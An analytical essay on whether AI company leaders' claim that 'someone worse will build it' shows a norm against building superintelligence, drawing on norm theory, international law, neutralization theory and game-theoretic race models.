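# "If we don't build it, someone worse will": whether the justification shows a norm against building superintelligence

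## The puzzle and the rule in question

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Leaders of these companies have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. They often justify developing it anyway by saying that if they stopped, a less careful company, or China, would build it instead. Scholars who study norms, the shared standards by which people judge conduct, often read such a justification as a sign that the speaker senses that the act breaks a rule. The question here is whether such a rule exists against building superintelligence, and how much these justifications can reveal about it.

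Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, similarly defines it in its *Statement on Superintelligence* as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has specified exactly where it begins. Companies and critics both treat it as still to come, so the current dispute is about work towards it.

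The best-known warning is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the American nonprofit published on 30 May 2023, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of three frontier AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

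The sentence contains no rule about building. A person could sign it and keep training models without breaking their word, for instance because they believe their own work lowers the risk. It is puzzling only when compared with what the signatories were doing, and the companies noticed this themselves. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the statement, Altman, Sutskever and their colleague Greg Brockman acknowledged that existential risk was possible and then addressed "why we are building this technology at all". They answered that they expected it to lead to a much better world, and that stopping it would be risky and difficult because the cost of building falls each year, more groups are trying, and even a global surveillance regime might not work.

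Anthropic gave its own answer in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character it intends for its model, Claude. The document calls the company's position "peculiar" because Anthropic is developing what it believes might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It denies that this is a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This answers a charge of inconsistency, which a critic could bring without thinking it wrong to build powerful AI, so a company can explain itself even when there is no norm against what it does.

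### What a norm is

A norm is a shared standard of what actors of a given kind ought to do, and breaching it draws disapproval. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) reported general agreement in political science that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They stressed that "oughtness" sets norms apart from other rules. They also treated norms as a matter of degree, since a standard may hold in one region and not in another, and agreement on it may be wide or limited. Here the actors are the frontier AI companies, and perhaps the governments that could restrain them.

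Much regular or restrained behaviour has nothing to do with norms. Brushing one's teeth in the morning, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), is a habit. Nearly everyone does it, but not because they expect others to. California's SB 53, which sets safety duties for developers of frontier AI, is a law. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) explains that laws are written down and carry formal penalties, whereas norms are often unspoken and people enforce them informally, through gossip, ridicule or exclusion.

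A vegetarian who believes that nobody ought to eat meat, in a society where almost everyone does, has a private moral conviction. The case comes from a debate about the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which Waluchow's *Lessons from Hart* reviews. The vegetarian may be right, but the society does not share the standard. Even a thousand such vegetarians would have no norm among them if each thought the others saw nothing wrong with eating meat. The organisers of the 2023 statement were trying to address a similar difficulty. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that each expert would know what the others thought.

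A company that delays a new model until its data centres can carry the traffic is being prudent. If it launched early and the service failed, people would call the decision foolish rather than wrong. With superintelligence, prudence is unusually hard to tell apart from following a norm, because a system that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so refusing to build it would be sensible even if there were no norms. A company's caution is therefore weak evidence of a norm. How people respond to a company that acts recklessly is better evidence.

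On Hart's account, as Waluchow presents it, a group has a social rule when its members follow a pattern of behaviour and also treat it as a common standard, criticising those who depart from it, themselves included, and accepting such criticism as justified. No rule against working towards superintelligence could meet the first condition among companies that are doing that work. Finnemore and Sikkink require less. They separate the existence of a norm from behaviour, since otherwise nobody could ask whether the norm affects behaviour.

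A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the lower bar. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer who counted only acts of sharing would have found no norm, but it is hard to explain why the hunters avoided company unless they still felt bound to share. The lower bar also suits a rule that may only be emerging, though it relies almost entirely on evidence of what people say and how others respond.

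Bicchieri also distinguished social norms from moral ones. People follow a social norm on condition that others follow it, so a club member who has not paid dues can reasonably argue that nobody else pays. A moral norm is unconditional, which is why a soldier who has killed prisoners cannot defend the act by saying that the whole unit did the same. An executive who says that a less careful rival will build superintelligence anyway is making an argument close to the club member's. Whether listeners accept it is a clue to what sort of rule, if any, they have in mind.

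### Three rules that are easily confused

People who speak of a norm against superintelligence may mean any of three candidate norms:

- Do not build superintelligence at all.
- Do not build superintelligence before people can control it.
- Do not race to build it.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, has come close to the outright ban. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot". Some Americans also support a permanent ban. The usual headline figure from the survey of 2,000 adults behind the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is 64%, which combines people who wanted no superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable with people who wanted none ever. According to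 Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% chose "never", which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so there is reason for some caution about its figures. Still, only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", and the questions would have to be very slanted to account for that.

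The best-known wording of the rule about control is in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the institute now counts 71,390 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition that stays in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Because of the second condition, the prohibition would still cover a perfectly controllable system if the public rejected it.

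Builders have endorsed versions of this rule too. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without the ability to align and control them robustly. The word "obviously" implies that the rule is common ground. But the rule covers only deployment, so a company could build such a system and study it in its own laboratories without breaking it.

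In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs went further on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more capable successors without human direction. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". "Pursue" covers research as well as release. Ten weeks later the investor Geoff Ralston begged everyone building frontier AI to stop. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asked for clear evidence of safety before anyone takes the step to self-improving AI, which is almost the same standard as Lehane's. The two differ over whether current work already violates that standard.

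The rule against racing concerns pace and motive. A company races when it speeds up, or refuses to slow down, because a rival will not wait. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, and in 2025 it asked them to share "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". In September 2026 world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical measures. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk had supported a slowdown earlier that month.

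Anyone who follows the outright ban also follows the rule about control, but a company can break either the rule about control or the rule against racing without breaking the other. A company without rivals could slowly build a system that can't be controlled. Another could race to the last step before superintelligence and then wait for years until it had solved the problem of control.

Suppose a chief executive announced: "We will never build a superintelligence that we cannot control. Our rivals would, so we have to get there first." The first sentence follows the rule about control. The second breaks the rule against racing, and the plan as a whole breaks the outright ban, since the company intends to build superintelligence. The reason for racing also depends on the rule about control, because the rivals are considered worse for being willing to break it. A listener who took the announcement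 as evidence of "the norm against superintelligence" would mistake support for the rule about control for support for a different rule. The mix is less stark in real documents. Lehane, for example, set a condition on self-improving AI and in the same post called national safety rules essential to American leadership.

### Two readings of the explanation

On the first reading, the executives' felt need to justify building superintelligence shows that a norm against it is emerging, though their companies do not yet follow it. People seldom defend conduct that nobody holds against them, and Finnemore and Sikkink count justifications among the evidence scholars can use to detect a norm.

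On the second reading, the explanation has made racing acceptable. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, raised this worry in TIME soon after the 2023 statement. She described both the warning about extinction and the fear that "someone less responsible will" sprint ahead, and argued that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune need in order to pursue their interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, see a wider change of the same kind. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a "cultural normalization of extreme risk" in a field where colleagues casually swap estimates of the chance of catastrophe, often above 10%, and keep working.

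The readings lead to different predictions. If a norm is emerging, executives should explain themselves mainly to people who would disapprove, and more carefully as disapproval grows. If racing has become acceptable, the explanation should shrink to a stock phrase that listeners don't challenge, and eventually disappear. As Finnemore and Sikkink observe, conduct that fits a deeply internalised norm provokes no reaction.

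Both readings can be true at once if they apply to different norms. The chief executive in the invented example takes the rule about control for granted and treats racing as normal. The readings can also be true for different audiences. Most of the American public rejects fast development, so an executive who addresses them has something to justify, while a colleague may not want an explanation. However, around half of the respondents in the Future of Life Institute survey expected companies to develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. On Bicchieri's theory, people comply with a social norm when they believe both that others approve of it and that others will follow it. On this evidence, many Americans hold the first belief but not the second.

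## Why scholars read justifications as signs of a norm

The idea that a justification reveals a norm comes from a short passage in Finnemore and Sikkink's article. They argued that researchers can only have indirect evidence of a norm, but that norms "prompt justifications for action" and leave a long trail of communication to study. Their example was the American defence of land mines. In December 1997 more than 120 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States stayed out and explained why it still needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink concluded that the American government recognised the emerging norm, because otherwise "there would be no need to mention, explain, or justify" the mines.

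The example is convincing because armies seldom explain why they keep equipment that nobody objects to, such as radios or lorries in Korea. Researchers could also check the conclusion against the treaty, which stated the rule and had a list of signatories. The inference depends only on what the American government thought it had to explain in the 1990s, so later changes in its policy on mines don't affect it.

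### Breaches and defences in international law

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, reasoned in a similar way in 1986, when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had trained and supplied the contras, a rebel force, and had laid mines in Nicaraguan ports. The Court had to work out what customary international law required. This unwritten law comes from what states do and accept as binding, and states often break its rules against force and intervention.

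The Court required only that states generally follow a rule and that, when one departs from it, the others usually treat this as a breach and not as the start of a new rule. When a state acts against a recognised rule but appeals to an exception within it, the Court said, this attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the defence fails. The United States said that it was protecting El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica from armed attack. Its defence failed because the Court found that no such attack had taken place. But the Court also noted that the United States had relied only on the established right of collective self-defence and had not claimed any new right to intervene.

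This supports Finnemore and Sikkink less than it may seem to. The Court was discussing the ban on force, a rule that states already recognised. Both Nicaragua and the United States accepted it, and the Court still held that their agreement was not enough without supporting practice. Nobody can assume that a rule against building superintelligence already exists, so an executive's defence cannot confirm one in the way the Court described.

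The judgment is more useful for how it distinguishes between the kinds of reasons a state gives. American officials had sometimes explained interventions by citing another country's ideology or the size of its arsenal. The Court treated these explanations as statements of policy, in which officials said why the United States wanted to intervene but not that the law allowed it. Similarly, a chief executive who says that AI will cure diseases is explaining why the company wants to build it, while one who says that a less careful company would otherwise build it first is explaining why building it is permissible.

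The Court added that when a state appeals to an unprecedented exception, the rule may change if other states accept the exception in principle. The best-known wordings of the rule about control contain no exception for a company with less careful rivals. An executive who relies on such an exception is therefore proposing to change the rule, and whether it changes depends on how others respond.

Other people's responses matter outside the courts as well. A norm against drunk driving can exist even in a place where half the drivers drive drunk. The evidence for it would be that people condemn drunk driving and that the drivers make excuses. After the unrest of May 1968, France took emergency measures against imports. The measures had no basis in the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time, but France asked its trading partners for understanding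 and they gave it. Both sides would have had little reason to do this if they had thought the rules no longer applied, although some scholars have taken the episode as a sign of cynicism and fading respect for the treaty.

### The inference step by step

Applied to superintelligence, the inference runs as follows:

1. An executive explains why the company is working towards superintelligence, either unprompted or in reply to criticism.
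2. The explanation treats this work as something that needs a special reason.
3. If there were no norm against the work, the executive would not need a special reason.
4. The executive therefore senses a norm.

An executive's explanation is better evidence of a norm when it is unprompted, because the speaker has anticipated an objection. If the executive is answering a critic, the critic's disapproval is better evidence than the answer, and a researcher who counts both may be counting the same disapproval twice. Few explanations on this subject are entirely unprompted. OpenAI anticipated an objection in its 2023 post on governing superintelligence, but the post appeared two months after a widely reported open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest models.

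Whether the explanation offers a special reason depends on its content. Companies often say that their products will do good, but a tractor manufacturer does not usually add that a worse manufacturer would make tractors if it stopped. OpenAI's post promised benefits too, but it also argued against stopping, and only that argument suggests that someone might think the company ought to stop. The argument also fits a formula by the political scientist James Fearon, which Finnemore and Sikkink adopt: "Good people do (or do not do) X in situations A, B, C". Someone who gives a special reason is claiming that their situation is not A, B or C.

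The claim that nobody would give such a reason without a norm is the weakest part of the inference. An executive could have several other motives:

- Avoiding regulation. If lawmakers believe that foreign rivals will build superintelligence anyway, they have less reason to restrict companies at home. The argument is worth making whenever lawmakers might act, whatever they think about the morality of building.
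- Recruiting. Engineers who worry about the risks may prefer to work for a company that presents itself as the careful one.
- Advertising. A product that could endanger humanity must be very powerful, and an investor may hear the warning as a forecast of profits.
- Legal protection. A company that has disclosed a danger and recorded its reasons for going ahead is in a better position if investors or victims later sue.
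- Easing one's conscience. People with a private conviction that their work is wrong may mainly be trying to persuade themselves.
- Answering a question. Anyone who says that their product could kill everyone will hear the question of why they are making it, and the answer will sound like a justification.

We would need to examine what the leaders of AI companies said, and to whom, to learn which of these motives moved them. In general, a selfish motive does not rule out a norm. Recruiting people with a justification works best if they disapprove of reckless building, and lawmakers may want to act because their voters disapprove. Finnemore and Sikkink objected to treating norms and rational calculation as opposites, since people often pursue their interests by appealing to norms. But each of these motives could also lead people to give the same justification if there were no norm against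 superintelligence.

Even if the executive senses a norm, it may not be a norm against building superintelligence. Nearly every society disapproves of people who expose others to serious danger without their consent. If the owner of a chemical plant explains to the neighbours why the plant must store a toxic gas, this shows that the owner knows about that general norm, but not that there is a special norm against the gas. An executive who defends work on superintelligence may also have only the general norm in mind. The American explanations about Korea were easier to interpret because they concerned the weapon that the treaty had singled out.

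### How much a justification is worth as evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a norm against building superintelligence exists, and the evidence is that an executive offers a justification for building it. All the figures that follow are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

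Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the norm exists. Suppose also that executives would justify themselves 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 9. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, 200 have the norm, and 180 of these contain a justification. Of the 800 worlds without the norm, 80 contain a justification. The norm therefore exists in 180 of the 260 worlds with a justification, so hearing one should raise the researcher's estimate from 20% to about 69%.

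If the other motives are common enough that executives would justify themselves 60% of the time even without a norm, justifications will appear in 480 of the 800 worlds without one. They also appear in 180 worlds with a norm. The researcher who hears a justification should therefore put the chance of a norm at 180 in 660, or about 27%, only slightly more than the original 20%.

| Chance of a justification if the norm exists | Chance of a justification if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the norm after a justification |
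|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 70% | 10% | 7 | 64% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 29% |

The table shows that the result depends heavily on how often people justify themselves when no norm exists, and only slightly on how often they do so when one does. Finnemore and Sikkink's remark about land mines implies that people almost never justify themselves without a norm. That is plausible for a routine weapon on a particular border, but much less plausible for a technology whose own makers call it a possible cause of human extinction, because people will ask about it whether or not a norm exists.

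When executives would often justify themselves even without a norm, silence is stronger evidence than a justification. Suppose 90% would offer a justification if there were a norm and 60% would if there were not. An executive who built superintelligence without explaining why would then lower the chance of a norm from 20% to about 6%, a bigger change in the odds than a justification would produce in the other direction. The existing explanations therefore at least rule out the possibility that executives feel free to ignore the question.

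Executives' explanations are not independent of one another, because executives answer the same questions from the same journalists and hear and repeat each other's arguments. Ten independent explanations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the chance of a norm from 20% to about 94%, but ten versions of one talking point may raise it little more than one version would.

Better evidence would be behaviour that the other motives do not explain, such as an executive admitting to staff in private that the company's work would be wrong if its rivals stopped. A private admission does not help with advertising or lobbying. If such admissions occur 30% of the time with a norm and 5% of the time without one, a single admission would raise the chance of a norm from 20% to 60%. Most executives, however, would never make one even if the norm existed.

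### Disputing a rule or disputing its application

Later research has looked more closely at what a justification disputes. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguished disputes over a norm's application from disputes over its validity. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, define both. People dispute a norm's application when they ask whether it covers a situation, what it requires there or what its terms mean. They dispute its validity when they question whether it should govern situations of that kind at all.

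An executive who defends their company by saying "this system is not superintelligent" or "we know how to control it" accepts the rule against building superintelligence that nobody can control, and disputes only how it applies. One who defends their company by saying that humanity should build superintelligence even if nobody can control it disputes whether the rule is valid.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect disputes over how to apply a norm to clarify it and often strengthen it. Their example is the responsibility to protect, which governments adopted at the United Nations in 2005. It commits each government to protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other countries to step in if it fails. When Myanmar's ruling generals refused foreign help after a cyclone, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner argued that the principle applied, but other governments disagreed.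 The dispute clarified that the principle does not generally cover natural disasters, and nobody involved denied that governments must protect their people from atrocities.

By contrast, the dispute over the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982, moved from how to apply the ban to whether there should be one. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that this shift increasingly undermined the ban. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) extends the comparison to six cases, including torture, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only their application and the dispute did not become permanent. These six cases cannot establish that the attacks weakened the norms, since people may also feel freer to attack a norm that is already weak.

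Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how a norm applies when it is vague, and fewer when it only forbids something. The rule "do not build superintelligence before people can control it" only forbids something, but "superintelligence" and "control" are vague. Companies and critics would therefore argue about how the rule applies even if they all sincerely accepted it.

The argument about a less careful rival is difficult to classify. Someone who makes it appears to accept that building is generally wrong and to dispute only whether the norm applies in this situation. Yet almost every company can name a rival that it considers less careful. If each may build for that reason, the exception covers everyone and the rule no longer forbids anything. Lesch and colleagues warn that a dispute over application can conceal a deeper challenge, or can gradually hollow out a norm while appearing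 to respect it. They give the example of conservative American governments that use the language of human rights while opposing women's reproductive rights. To tell whether an executive is doing something similar, one would need to know when the exception stops applying. Executives who can describe circumstances in which the company would have to stop have accepted a rule, which is probably not true of those who can't.

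Open disagreement about whether to forbid superintelligence does not count against a norm that is still emerging. Lesch and colleagues note that disputes over validity also help new norms develop and replace old ones. According to *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, even a challenge that rejects a norm reaffirms that it exists. Authoritarian governments, on this account, attack human rights because they can't ignore them. This is partly true, but it makes evidence of a norm too easy to find. People also attack proposals that have never become norms, and if both defending an act and rejecting the rule count as signs of a norm, almost any public argument will appear to reveal one.

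### Agreeing on the reason and agreeing on the act

Stimmer (2019), in *Norm Contestation in International Politics*, classified disputes differently, by whether the parties agree on each of the two parts of an appeal to a norm. She calls the reason the frame, and the act that supposedly follows from it the claim. This gives four possible outcomes, because the parties can agree on both, only the frame, only the claim, or neither.

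| | Agreement on the act | Disagreement on the act |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the reason | Norm clarification | Norm recognition |
| Disagreement on the reason | Norm neglect | Norm impasse |

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most governments accepted that the right of self-defence covers state-sponsored terrorism and that it permitted the United States to intervene in Afghanistan. This was norm clarification, and governments knew what to expect in similar cases. In the dispute before the Iraq war of 2003, members of the Security Council relied on the same resolution about the threat from Iraq but disagreed over whether it called for weapons inspections or an invasion. Stimmer calls this norm recognition, which can be fairly stable as long as no party acts in a way that blatantly contradicts the shared reason.

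Agreement is less durable when states agree on an act but not on the reasons for it. In 2011 the Security Council approved a no-fly zone over Libya although its members gave different reasons for it. In Stimmer's terms this was norm neglect, and it left open what they would do next time. The worst outcome for a norm is an impasse. In 2008 the United States and most European governments recognised Kosovo as a state, while Russia insisted that the territory belonged to Serbia. Months later each side adopted the argument it had just rejected, when Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia and the Western governments insisted that these belonged to Georgia.

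Lehane and Ralston are close to norm recognition because they set almost the same standard for self-improving AI, though they disagree about current work. If Stimmer is right, a shared reason like this narrows the dispute, because a company that has accepted it can no longer defend an act that plainly violates it. Agreement on the act alone would mean less. If a company postponed a powerful model because it was short of computer chips, and campaigners praised the delay because the model was dangerous, the two sides would have no shared rule to rely on once the chips arrived.

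Stimmer also describes governments that want a rule to stay in force for others while they claim an exception for themselves. The United States called Kosovo a special case partly for this reason. She expects such a government to point to its own trustworthiness, especially when it is trying to hide conduct that others would condemn. An executive who says "we are the careful ones" makes the same kind of appeal. It implies that other companies should not be free to build, which gives some support to a rule, but the speaker gives up little by supporting a rule that restricts only competitors.

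### Whose norm a justification reveals

Researchers may conclude from a justification that the speaker holds the norm, that the speaker expects an audience to hold it, or that many people hold it. Each conclusion needs its own evidence.

A justification alone is poor evidence that the speaker holds the norm, since a cynic can give the same one. The International Court of Justice therefore compared the American defence with American conduct. A state that uses force in self-defence is supposed to report it to the Security Council at once, and the United States had not done so. El Salvador, which the United States claimed to be defending, officially declared itself the victim of an armed attack only long after the American operations had begun. The Court concluded that the states concerned had not behaved as though there were an armed attack. A company's justification can be checked in a similar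 way. An executive who really is building superintelligence only because a worse rival would should welcome an enforceable rule that stopped both companies, and should take fewer risks when rivals fall behind.

A justification is better evidence of what the speaker's intended audience believes than of what the speaker believes. Even a cynic who invents a reason has to guess what listeners care about. Stimmer makes this point about governments that do as they please but choose their legal arguments carefully, which suggests they know the public expects a legal justification. But the speaker may guess wrong. An executive may overestimate how much people disapprove, or may fear an audience that is worried about its own safety and has no view about right and wrong. A justification that an executive offers to legislators is also little evidence of what AI researchers think.

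The companies' justifications alone can't show that the norm is widely shared, however many there are. For international norms, Finnemore and Sikkink set the threshold at roughly a third of all states, including those whose cooperation is essential to the norm's purpose. The whaling ban shows how much the support of those essential states can matter. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, fewer than a third of the world's states endorsed the ban, but all the former whaling states except Norway approved it, and commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the 1980s. For superintelligence, the essential actors are the few companies that could build it and the governments that could stop them, and majorities in opinion surveys can't replace their agreement.

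A company's silence can't show that it agrees with a rival's justification either. Stimmer counts a government's silence as agreement because international law does, and a state that doesn't object to a new interpretation may later be bound by it. Companies don't have this reason to object. When an executive defends building superintelligence and rival executives don't reply, the rivals may accept the reason, reject it privately or see no advantage in arguing.

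## What "someone worse will" claims and what it concedes

People can defend an act by offering an excuse or a justification. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. In his 1956 lecture "A Plea for Excuses", the philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example of a person who drops a tea tray. The person could offer an excuse by blaming a wasp, or a justification by explaining that the crash headed off a quarrel. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, draws on Austin's lecture and notes that it has been hard to agree on exactly what separates excuses from justifications.

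In *Accounts* (1968), the sociologists Scott and Lyman treated excuses and justifications as two kinds of "account", a statement people make to explain untoward behaviour and "bridge the gap between actions and expectations". On this definition, people give an account only when someone expected them to act differently. But the definition cannot prove that a norm exists, because a researcher has to find the expectation before calling an executive's remark an account.

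"If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a justification because the speaker accepts that the company is building the technology and argues that this is right, given what others would do. "Our investors left us no choice" would be an excuse. The bare claim that someone else will build it anyway can be an excuse, meaning that nobody should blame the company for an outcome it can't change, or a justification, meaning that building does no extra harm and is therefore permissible.

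Officials in large organisations often make the same claim. Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that when many people contribute to a decision, judging each of them personally is better than blaming the hierarchy or the whole group. If "someone else would have done it" were always a valid excuse, everyone could escape blame by pointing to the others. The claim is stronger when the substitute would do more harm. Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer, stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would do worse.

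### Neutralization

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked why young offenders break laws that they seem to believe in. They proposed that offenders remain committed to ordinary norms but learn justifications, called techniques of neutralization, that let them suspend a norm before breaking it. The techniques work because few norms are absolute. The ban on killing, for instance, does not cover enemy soldiers in combat. An influential theory of the time held instead that delinquents follow a moral code of their own that inverts respectable values. Sykes and Matza doubted this because many delinquents felt guilt or shame when caught, admired honest people and had rules about whom they could rob.

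The five techniques are to deny responsibility, to deny that the act injures anyone, to deny that there is a real victim, to condemn one's critics, and to appeal to a higher loyalty. The "someone worse" argument is closest to the last. People who appeal to a higher loyalty break a norm because they think another is more pressing, not because they reject it. An executive might agree that nobody should build a dangerous machine but think that keeping it from reckless people matters more.

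In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019) sorted 1,251 different neutralizations from earlier research. They put "someone else will, and in a worse way" among the attempts to negate a norm, next to other comparisons with worse offenders, and "Why should I be the first?" among the attempts to blame circumstances. In their view, people who blame circumstances acknowledge that they have violated a norm, since otherwise they would have no responsibility to deny. People who negate the norm deny that they did anything deviant. If this is right, an executive who says "I would stop if the others did" concedes more than one who says "someone worse would do it".

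Sykes and Matza studied juvenile crime, and Kaptein and van Helvoort kept only statements about deviant behaviour, so these researchers knew which norm was at stake before they looked at what people said. Their work shows how people talk when they break a norm, but not how often people talk the same way when there is no norm. The fact that executives talk like delinquents therefore doesn't show that they are breaking a norm they believe in. Sykes and Matza also warned that much of the evidence for delinquents' guilt came from clinical impressions.

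Sykes and Matza also suggested that some delinquents might be so isolated from law-abiding people that they needed no justifications. This fits the idea that executives justify themselves mainly to people who would disapprove.

### Four forms of the argument

Executives and their critics often treat four different arguments as one.

| Form | Typical wording | What the speaker can grant about building |
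|---|---|---|
| Replacement argument | "Someone else will do it" | It is bad, but abstaining changes nothing |
| "Someone worse" argument | "Someone worse will do it" | It is bad, but abstaining leads to something worse |
| Conditional restraint | "I would stop if the others did" | It is bad that everyone continues, but stopping alone achieves too little |
| Race argument | "We must win" | Nothing |

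Elon Musk gave an unusually pure version of the replacement argument in June 2025. If Anyone Builds It quotes him as saying that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He did not claim in these remarks that he would be more careful than anyone else. His earlier reluctance suggests that he saw something bad in building. If the outcome is the same either way, the argument removes a reason not to build but gives no reason to build, and Musk's reason was that he preferred to take part.

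The "someone worse" argument does give a reason to build. It also commits the speaker to a ranking of builders, which others can dispute.

Someone can make the race argument without conceding that there is anything bad about building the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that a rival is racing or probably will. None of these assumptions implies that building AGI is wrong. Two governments could race to develop a vaccine on similar grounds and both be proud of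 developing it.

Conditional restraint is a promise whose credibility depends on what the speaker would prefer once the others had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four sets of payoffs for two actors, where higher numbers are better, to show how this preference can vary.

| View of the situation | Both hold back | I race alone | Both race | I hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
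| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does better by racing, whatever the other does. An executive with these preferences who promised to stop if a rival stopped would be tempted to break the promise once the rival did, because racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint only 3. The same executive could still sincerely want an enforced agreement, since 3 is better than the 2 that each gets if both race. In the bottom row, an actor does best by holding back if its rival holds back, so the promise is credible without enforcement.

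Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as rankings. If we still take the bottom row literally, holding back is better when the rival is more than one-third likely to hold back too. In the row above it, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on the gains from cooperation.

### George the chemist and the hundred bandits

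The best-known philosophical example of the "someone worse" argument comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the post will exist anyway and, if George turns it down, will go to a chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research with more zeal.

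Williams thought that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on overall well-being, would have to say that George should obviously take the job. He objected that they would be holding George as responsible for the other chemist's actions as for his own, and asking him to set aside convictions central to his life. According to Kagan (2011), critics of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, hold that an act can be wrong even when its results are good overall. On that view, George could accept every factual claim his colleague makes and still refuse.

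The case supports AI companies less than it seems to. George would fill an existing post, so the laboratory would employ one chemist whether or not he took it. A new AI company adds a competitor instead of replacing its rival. George would also do good by working slowly. A company that hopes to build superintelligence before a reckless rival has to work at least as fast as the rival, so it gives up much of what made George the better candidate.

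Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a similar scientist, along with the argument that Britain might as well sell arms to South Africa because another country would. It also examines a different argument, that one's own act makes no difference because its effect is too small to notice. Suppose a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can detect what any one bandit took, yet the whole village goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager.

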